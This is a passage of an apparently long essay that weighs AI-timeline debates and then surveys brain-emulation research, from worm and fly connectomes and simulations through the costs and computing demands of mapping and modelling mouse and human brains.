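Patel's inference depends on progress in AI research following progress in mathematics. Mathematics did go from a first well-known result to the Riemann hypothesis in six months, so any argument based on current weakness is risky. But Epoch AI's October test is more direct evidence about AI research, and it was a clear failure. In a debate Patel hosted later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for when all work would be automated. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

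Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the same Davos meeting that AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. He put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50% and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory and planning. He also said it was much harder to propose an important conjecture than to prove one. Results since then do not contradict him, because the most famous problems they addressed had been posed by people.

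Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, goes further and thinks that training on text will never lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that language is easy compared with the physical world, and that a machine cannot plan unless it can predict the results of its actions. He cites the lack of household robots as evidence. His point about robots is fair, but the Othello experiments showed that a network can build an internal model from text alone, and a long proof also requires planning. Richard Sutton objected in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models imitate what people write, have no goals in the world and do not learn from what happens to them. Training by reward answers part of this objection, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but that learning stops when the developers fix the weights.

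Mitchell gives no date. She calls current AI "jagged" because its performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on a similar one, whereas in people related skills tend to go together. She accepts that training models to reason has improved them, but thinks that tests made for people make machines look more capable than they are.

None of these critics recommends copying a brain. LeCun wants to train networks on video, and Sutton wants programs that learn from their own experience, so both expect some kind of learning machine to succeed. They disagree with Amodei about what such a machine should learn from and when it should stop learning.

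Landgrebe and Smith reject both routes. They start from the fact that a learned rule comes with a guarantee only if future cases resemble the training examples statistically. They hold that human life is non-ergodic, which roughly means that what happens on one path depends on its history, so an average over many cases can mislead. Their example is a gamble that multiplies your money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player's money shrinks by about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has half a percent of it left. They conclude that no set of examples can represent the situations an intelligent being will meet.

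The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion is much too strong. A method without a guarantee can still succeed, and people have no guarantee in new situations either. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted in October 2026 that machines would be unable to handle sequences missing from their training material. The Riemann proof, which came six weeks later, is a very long sequence of that kind. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and so is not the open world they mean. They concede that faulty tests do not prove their case.

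Landgrebe and Smith argue against brain emulation that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that even a perfect copy would follow only one path and could not predict an open environment. The second objection misses the purpose of an emulation, which is to respond to events as a brain does, not to forecast them. They themselves say that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation. Their first objection is serious only if a model has to include every particle. Neuroscientists can test whether less detail is enough by modelling animals whose nervous systems are small enough to map completely.

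## 1986 to 2026: Wiring diagrams and working models of worms, flies and fish

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, few enough for an ordinary computer to model all of them, but as of 2026 nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published its wiring diagram, the first for any animal, after 15 years' work. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the group tried to trace the cells with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, gave up, and traced them through printed electron micrographs with coloured pens. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between cells.

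The map was a composite of five animals and left a large gap among the neurons along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which filled most of the gap in 2011, argued that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient. An electron micrograph shows where a synapse is, but usually not whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly.

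To find that out, researchers have to record from living worms. They give the neurons a protein that glows when calcium flows into an active cell, and film the glow through the worm's transparent body. In crawling worms they have filmed about 150 neurons at once, half the nervous system, at fewer than two pictures a second and for 16 minutes per animal. The body bends constantly, so it is hard to tell which glowing dot is which neuron. Electrodes are fast enough to follow a neuron's voltage, but they reach only one or a few cells, and the experimenter has to cut the worm open and hold it still.

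### Switching on one neuron at a time

Recordings alone also can't show which neuron drives which, since two neurons may be active together only because a third drives both. Randi, Sharma and colleagues therefore activated the neurons one by one (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, held each worm still, aimed a brief pulse of light at a single neuron every 30 seconds and filmed the others. With 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, a signal reliably reached the second neuron. The true share is probably higher, because the team set a strict statistical standard.

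They compared these responses with the predictions of a brain model built from the wiring. The real responses tended to be larger where the model predicted large ones. But the model predicted the size of each pair's response so poorly that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate (*R*² was below zero). Adjusting the strength and sign of the synapses to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

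Part of the reason is that the worm's neurons also send signals outside their synapses by releasing neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, and the wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the wiring model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides.

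Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The brain model relied on guesses about timing, and the added genes made the worms sluggish. But RID strongly affects neurons it is barely wired to, and that finding does not depend on the guesses. Emulating a worm will probably require a map of its peptides and receptors as well as its wiring.

### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

In 2011, volunteers started OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to build a complete virtual worm. It connects a model of the worm's neurons, which uses equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, to a simulated body in water. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values for the rest from similar channels in other animals. The virtual worm can crawl. But in the version the team described in 2018, signals went only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the body touched could affect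 the neurons, and the worm could not look for food or learn.

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and a body with 96 muscles, and its worm zigzags towards food as a real one does. The team checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together in roughly the same pattern as in films of real worms. This match is therefore partly built in, and other synapse settings might have produced it equally well. The zigzag is better evidence, but it is a single behaviour, and the model includes only 45% of the worm's neurons.

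Researchers can also predict a worm's neural activity without using its wiring. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could forecast activity up to 20 seconds ahead. The error fell steadily with more data, as it does for language models. Extending that trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that forecasting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a network would learn only from the kinds of activity in its recordings, so it might still be wrong about what happens when someone activates the neuron RID.

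### Complete maps of the fly

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm and does far more, including flying, courting, fighting and remembering experiences. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues presented the map in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software traced the cells, and people corrected its mistakes.

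That map left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

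A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord had appeared in *Nature* that June. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes the map's main finding, that the neurons controlling a part of the body usually get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. Central regions of the brain have only weak connections to these local loops. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard who worked on the map, thinks that the loops cause most actions directly and that the central brain acts more like a supervisor. If she is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what makes a fly move.

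### A brain model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female map into a working model. They used an earlier version with 127,400 neurons. Most of the neurons still missing from that version were light receptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

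d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀))/*T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts and *g* is the input from other neurons. The input pushes the voltage away from rest, and the voltage leaks back at a rate set by *T*, which is 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with a *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike changes *g* in the neurons it reaches by

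*w* = number of synapses × (1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is negative if the neuron seems to release GABA or glutamate, which the team assumed always inhibit, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a neuron with 100 synapses onto a resting neighbour fires once. The neighbour's *g* jumps to 27.5 millivolts but fades so quickly that the voltage rises by at most 4.3 millivolts, about 9 milliseconds later. The neighbour needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. Two such neurons firing together would make it fire, because they would raise its voltage by 8.7 millivolts. For one spike to trigger another by itself, the connection would need at least 162 synapses.

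Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier work and fitted only the 0.275, using a simple reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, which a motor neuron called MN9 lifts. They chose the value so that 100 spikes a second in the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate.

MN9's response to sugar is therefore not a prediction, but it does depend on the real wiring. MN9 fired in every run with the correct connection strengths and in only one of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled. To test the model's predictions, the team activated 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, both in the model and with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 also did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, while answering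 "no" every time would have been right about 92.

The model did better than that comparison suggests, because it also made surprising predictions. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weakly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons instead discourage feeding, but too weakly to stop flies from eating very sweet food, whereas a bitter taste would stop them. Experiments confirmed these predictions.

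Shiu and colleagues then tested the model on a separate circuit, in which sensors in the antennae trigger grooming. The model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had found. Two groups of sensors connect to one of those neurons, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that the neuron would respond strongly only to the first group, and recordings confirmed this. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups excite the neuron, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

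The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right, or 84% without the 106 types from the feeding region. This is impressive for a model with one fitted number. But most of the predictions concern whether a neuron responds or matters, and the team does not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

The model's mistakes help to show what it lacks. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This probably explains why it missed a neuron that seems to work by releasing others from inhibition. It also missed the importance of a neuron that appears to signal with neuropeptides, as RID does in the worm. The team also assumed that glutamate is inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

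### Adding a task to the wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to fill in what the wiring does not show. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike and that, between any two types, a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 numbers to learn, compared with more than a million for a network without a wiring map.

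The team set those numbers by gradient descent, training the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in scenes from *Sintel*, an animated film. A small added network read out the answer, but it received only one moment of activity at a time, so the modelled neurons had to detect the motion themselves. The team used no recordings of neural activity in training, and then compared the model with results from 26 published studies.

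Those studies had established whether 32 types of neuron respond more to brightening or to darkening. The team trained 50 versions of the model. The median of the ten best matched those findings for all 32 types, and the single best version matched them for 30. The models also correctly identified the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

The model needed both the real wiring and training. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it predicted preferences for light or dark but was poor at predicting which neurons detect direction. A trained network that had only the connections between cell types, without those between individual cells, predicted activity badly.

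Even with the same wiring and training task, the 50 models sometimes disagreed about how a neuron responds. A neuron called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. The models in which it did so had an average task error of 5.297, only slightly lower than the 5.316 for models in which it responded to downward motion and the 5.357 for those in which it responded to neither. Once researchers have measured T4c in a living fly, they can discard the models that get it wrong, and the remaining ones are also right about two neurons that send it signals. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from a few recordings if they know the wiring.

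Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, where they could check every unit. They gave a second network the first one's connections but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. When each unit had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching units in the two networks had a correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation was only 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the same task in many more ways. This is encouraging for brain modelling, since real brains are sparsely connected. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred from the fly's wiring, without training a network, that six types of visual neuron help it to see shapes, a prediction experimenters can test.

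### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Philip Shiu now works, showed a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The technical account that followed, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and explains where each part came from:

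| Part of the virtual fly | Origin |
|---|---|
| Brain's response to taste and to dust on the antennae | Wiring, through Shiu's model |
| Activity of visual neurons | Wiring and task training, through Lappalainen's model |
| Choice of neurons that control walking, turning, grooming and feeding | Earlier experiments on living flies |
| How much those neurons' firing changes the movement | Values that the team chose by hand |
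| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body with 87 joints | X-ray scan of a fly |

Eon's program exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on a virtual leg activates taste neurons, and the brain model computes which other neurons fire. To control the body, the program uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord. Each one adjusts a trained controller, which moves the joints. The wiring therefore largely determines that sugar leads to feeding and dust to grooming, but the controller produces the steps.

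Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it means the fly's lifelike walk is no evidence for the brain model.

The company calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative". The program calculates what the visual neurons would do and feeds the result into the brain model, but this has little effect on behaviour. The fly finds its food by taste cues. An object looming towards the fly can make neurons involved in escape fire in the brain model, but the team has not yet connected them to an escape movement.

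The simulated fly does not meet the minimum standard for an emulation in Zanichelli's report, which Shiu co-wrote. Its synapses never change, its neurons have no internal structure, and it largely lacks hunger, hormones and other internal states. Eon Systems itself warns against treating the video as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour. Shuffling the model's wiring, as Shiu's team did for feeding, would show how much of the behaviour depends on the mapped connections, but the company's account does not include such a test.

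In November 2026, Janelia researchers showed a model that connects the fly's nervous system to its body more directly. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), they rebuilt a fly's body from high-resolution images and joined each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors that send signals back. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons behaved much like those of living flies, and activating these neurons made it turn. The model replaces some of Eon's hand-made links with real anatomy. But it also uses machine learning, and the report gives no accuracy figures for it, so it is too early to say how much of the walking comes from the wiring.

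### Forecasting the activity of a fish's brain

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain at once. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours, at about one image a second. They held its head still, left its tail free to move and showed it nine kinds of visual scene. In one, stripes drifted beneath the fish, and it swam as if against a current.

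The recording serves as a test of forecasting. A program receives either 4 or 256 pictures and has to predict the activity of every neuron in the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error,

(1/*N*) Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

where *N* is the number of neurons, averaged over many starting points. Lueckmann and colleagues kept back a fifth of the recording from eight of the scenes for testing, and the whole of the ninth.

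The researchers compared trained networks with two simple forecasts. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other gives each neuron's usual response to whatever the fish is seeing. Most of the networks did better overall, but not in every case. When the networks were given only four pictures, just 53 of 120 training runs beat the usual-response forecast half a minute ahead.

One network worked directly on the film, so it could combine information from different neurons. It did better than the others when given four pictures, but only about as well as most of them when given 256. The others worked from a separate record of each neuron's activity. Only one of these designs could combine the records, and it did not clearly beat those that predicted each neuron from its own past. The neurons do influence one another, but 71,721 neurons have more than 5 billion possible influences,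 and two hours of recording may be far too little to learn which are real. A wiring diagram could rule out nearly all of them. Lueckmann and colleagues have imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and specialists are correcting the traced neurons. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues showed in 2024 that wiring can help in a small part of a fish's brain. They used synapse counts from about 3,000 brainstem neurons to predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, and the predictions matched recordings from 20 fish.

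The score can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 in one picture out of ten and 0 in the rest. A program that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.1. A program that predicts the burst one picture late has an error of 0.2, although it captures much more of what the neuron does. Lueckmann and colleagues accept that the score is limited and suggest adding measures of whether the predicted activity looks realistic. They also don't know how low the error could go, because part of the brain's activity is random.

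### What wiring alone predicts

A wiring-based model was right about most of the fly predictions that Shiu's team could check, but another model did worse than a simple average in the worm. The worm test was harder because it required predicting the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu's team mostly checked yes-or-no predictions about short, well-studied pathways. The worm may also be unusually difficult to model because peptides can cross such a small animal quickly. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide signals may be slower or weaker in larger brains.

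Wiring seems best at predicting which neurons a signal will reach and, if the signs of the connections are known, whether it will excite or inhibit them. It is much less informative about timing. For example, the random-valued version of Lappalainen's model was wrong about direction detection, which requires a neuron to compare signals that arrive at different moments.

Researchers could measure the missing strengths directly. Pospisil and colleagues propose this for the fly in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024), where "effectome" means a map of how strongly each neuron affects every other. The fly's brain has about 19 billion pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, but only about one in 10,000 has a synapse, so testing only those would leave about 2 million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other,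 which is false for RID in the worm and may sometimes be false in the fly.

Even a complete effectome would describe a brain only as it was when researchers measured it. Flies and worms learn from experience, but none of the wiring-based models changes its synapses as it runs. Researchers do not yet know the rules for those changes well enough to include them. A model without such changes could not have general intelligence, however accurately it reproduced an animal's reflexes.

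## 2015 to 2026: The step from flies to mice and humans

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Researchers have mapped a fly's whole nervous system but only small fragments of any mammal's, so anyone who models a complete mouse or human brain has to guess most of the wiring.

### Two fragments of cortex

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, after nine years' work. The researchers first filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, for nearly 19 hours in all, then imaged the same piece of brain with electron microscopes. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a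 neuron's output. A mouse brain is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, so the map covers about 0.2% of it.

Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues had published a human fragment of about the same size in 2024, taken from the temporal cortex of a patient during surgery for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but only 104 of the neurons in the first release had been fully checked. Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for its share of a whole brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The first is about right. The fragment is 1.05 cubic millimetres and a typical brain is about 1.2 million, so the share is about 0.00009%, or slightly less for a large brain. The second figure is nearly 90 times too small, probably because someone calculated the share as a fraction, about 0.000001, and added a percent sign. The fragment's share of neurons is smaller than its share of volume,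 about 0.00002%, because most human neurons are packed tightly into the cerebellum.

Two American projects each aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. One, led by Harvard, ran into changes in US government funding in early 2025 but seems to be continuing. The other, in Seattle, plans to use two electron microscopes with 91 beams each over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Scaling up from the Seattle project gives about 90, while a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, assumed 20. Even with the lowest figure, a mouse brain would take 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,700 times larger and would take about 270,000 microscope-years, so finishing in a decade would require 27,000 microscopes. A separate published estimate is 30,000.

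The images also need a great deal of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per point, a mouse brain would take up about a million terabytes and a human brain over two billion. Software can compress such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the human total to about 20 million terabytes.

### Enlarging the tissue

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Expansion microscopy, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2015, avoids this limit by making the tissue itself bigger. They soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and attach the tissue's proteins to it. When they add water, the gel swells and moves the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement. The smallest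 detail a microscope can then distinguish is

effective resolution = microscope's resolution ÷ expansion factor

Expanding tissue 16-fold improves a light microscope's effective resolution from 250 nanometres to about 16. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse cortex by roughly this much and could distinguish points about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and at that speed one microscope would need about 330 years to image a mouse brain. The tissue also becomes unwieldy, because expanding it 16-fold in every direction multiplies its volume by 4,096. A human brain would grow from 1.2 litres to about 4,900. One of the faster light microscopes has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but its images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron.

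The method can also show particular proteins, which may be a bigger advantage than its price. Electron micrographs reveal little about a synapse's chemistry, so the fly modellers had to assume that glutamate always inhibits. In expanded tissue, researchers can add glowing antibodies that stick to particular proteins. One team showed more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain this way. Staining for receptors could help to show what a synapse does to the next cell, although nobody yet knows which proteins a model needs or how to calculate a synapse's strength from them.

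### Following each neuron through the images

Software makes two kinds of mistake when it traces neurons. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons. A single merge can give a neuron thousands of false connections. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. At 40 hours each, correcting 70 million mouse neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people.

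PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates much of this checking. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already verified. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores whether the result has the branches, curves and proportions of a real neuron, and it rejects joins that look wrong. Schons says PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would leave 35 million hours for a mouse brain. But the same essay gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed a mouse brain would take about 6.7 million hours, roughly a fifth of the first figure.

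E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to carry genes for 18 proteins into the cells of a living mouse, and each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins. The researchers expand the brain tissue fivefold, then stain for a few proteins at a time. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if they are hundreds of micrometres apart.

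If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. A mouse brain has far more neurons than that, but a barcode only has to distinguish a fragment from other plausible matches nearby. With 100 wrong candidates and all barcodes equally common, the chance that any of them has the same barcode as the correct match is about 0.04%. Real barcodes are less evenly distributed, and staining can give the wrong barcode. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with single-colour staining. They are less promising for people because the viruses have to reach the neurons while the brain is alive, whereas PATHFINDER needs only images.

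### What a map would cost

The price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for flies and fish. For mice and rats, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Multiplying by the number of neurons shows how far prices still have to fall:

| Map | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fly, at recent prices | 140,000 | $100 | $14 million |
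| Mouse, with proofreading by hand | 70 million | $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Mouse, on a budget of $1 billion | 70 million | $14 | $1 billion |
| Human, at the fly's price | 86 billion | $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Human, on a budget of $1 billion | 86 billion | $0.012 | $1 billion |

Schons rounds the two targets to $10 and $0.01. The Wellcome Trust's report gave a lower estimate for proofreading a mouse brain by hand, at $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. It estimated that imaging would cost only $200–300 million.

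From 1986 to about 2024, the price per neuron fell 165-fold, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, it would take almost 70 years to fall from $100 to about a cent, so a cheap human map any sooner depends on automation making the price fall faster. Schons expects proofreading to become almost fully automatic, which would bring the first mouse map down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though the essay's opening says $100 million. PATHFINDER alone is not enough for this, because 35 million hours of proofreading would still cost nearly $900 million at $25 an hour, the rate implied by $1,000 for 40 hours' work.

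Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 to estimate that a first human map would cost about $100 billion. That is more than a dollar per neuron and 100 times the budget of a billion-dollar project.

### How much computing a brain model takes

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of neurons by the operations each one needs per second. Zanichelli and colleagues use about 300,000 for a neuron treated as a single point, and about 4 million for one divided into five compartments, each with its own voltage. The other rows come from published totals:

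| Estimate | Mouse, operations per second | Human, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five-compartment neurons | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Schons | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | about 10¹⁹ |
| The 2008 roadmap, with currents in every branch | not given | 10²² |

The roadmap's total is so high because it is based on an assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, over 2,000 times as many as five per neuron would give. The gap between Schons's total and the neuron-based figures is more surprising, since Schons led the project behind Zanichelli's report. The difference probably comes from the synapses. Published estimates of their number in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If there are 170 trillion and a program updates each one 10,000 times a second, using eight operations per update, it needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. This is close to Schons's total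 and about 40 times what five-compartment neurons need.

Most of those updates would be unnecessary, because neurons usually fire only a few times a second. A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating everything that has changed since the last spike. If this takes 100 operations and each synapse receives one spike a second, updating the synapses takes only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, less than updating the neurons. Estimates can therefore differ a thousandfold even when they assume the same biology.

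Memory use is harder to reduce. Recording a synapse's strength, target and recent activity takes perhaps 16 bytes, so 170 trillion synapses need 2.7 million gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest AI chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the synapses alone would take over 9,000 of them. A single chip could do the arithmetic for a mouse model with fairly simple neurons in real time, but the model needs 1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes of memory, which would take four to seven chips.

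The program also has to move the data. Reading every human synapse 10,000 times a second means reading 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second, which would take over 3 million chips that each read 8 × 10¹² bytes a second. Updating only on spikes solves most of this problem too, but the spikes still have to travel between thousands of chips, and the chips often wait for them. Assuming better hardware than researchers have used so far, Schons estimates that a simple model would need about 20 of these chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, so even a successful human emulation would at first be very expensive to use as a worker.

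### Runs at the scale of a human brain and a mouse cortex

In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported running a model with as many neurons as a human brain. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran at between 1/65 and about 1/120 of real-time speed, depending on how often the neurons fired. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at the slower speed.

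Most of the model's wiring was a guess. The team used scans of a living person's brain to estimate how many neurons each region has and how likely different regions are to be connected. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each containing about 2 million neurons on average, and did not show which neurons connect within a cube. The model also had only about 560 synapses per neuron, whereas a total of 170 trillion synapses would mean about 2,000 per neuron. The processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224,000 in total, which left fewer than five bytes per synapse even in the reduced model.

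Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. Its activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the scans. This is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because the scans average over huge numbers of neurons. The run mainly shows that a supercomputer can simulate this many simple neurons, and how fast it can do so.

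In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues in Japan and the United States presented a much more detailed model of a mouse's whole cortex. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and each neuron is divided into many compartments with their own currents. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds on Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The model has 2,900 synapses per neuron, which is much closer to the count in the MICrONS map than the count in Lu's model is to that of a human brain. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team inferred the connections from measurements of cell types and of the pathways between regions. The model also leaves out most of the mouse's neurons, since about 52 million of the 70 million are in the cerebellum.

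These two runs and the continuing lack of a faithful worm emulation fit the view of Schons and of Zanichelli and colleagues that computers are no longer the main obstacle.

### Measuring what the equations need

Training finds weights that work for an artificial network, but people building an emulation need the brain's own values, or values that make the model behave the same way. Even a simple model of a neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these values, and a detailed one can have millions. Researchers can estimate some of them by recording the neurons and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings.

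In a mouse, researchers can image up to a million neurons at once, but only about twice a second and only near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. This gives about 2 million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would give 14 billion, or 7,000 times as many. Electrodes can record individual spikes deep in the brain, but usually from only a few thousand neurons at a time. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons with one probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

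A model that matches recordings well may still be wrong in other ways. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues built a model of 230,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and adjusted its connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. But in 2023 another team found that the currents in the model flowed in the wrong pattern across the layers of the cortex. To correct this, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

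To model a whole mammal's brain, then, researchers will have to predict how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and proteins. Small animals are the obvious place to learn how, because researchers can record and map almost all of an animal's neurons. They can test such predictions in the mouse with the MICrONS data, because the team recorded and mapped the same neurons. No one has yet shown that a rule learned in a fish or in one part of the cortex would hold throughout a mouse's brain, let alone a person's.

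### Rules for learning

Like the fly models, the Fugaku and Fudan models include no lasting learning. Some synaptic changes last less than a second, but others last hours or years, and neurons also grow new connections over days and weeks.

Neuroscientists have some candidate rules for these changes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the neuron sending the signal fires just before the one receiving it, and weaker if it fires just after. A common formula for the change in strength is

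Δ*w* = *A*₊*e*^(−*t*/*τ*) if the sender fires first

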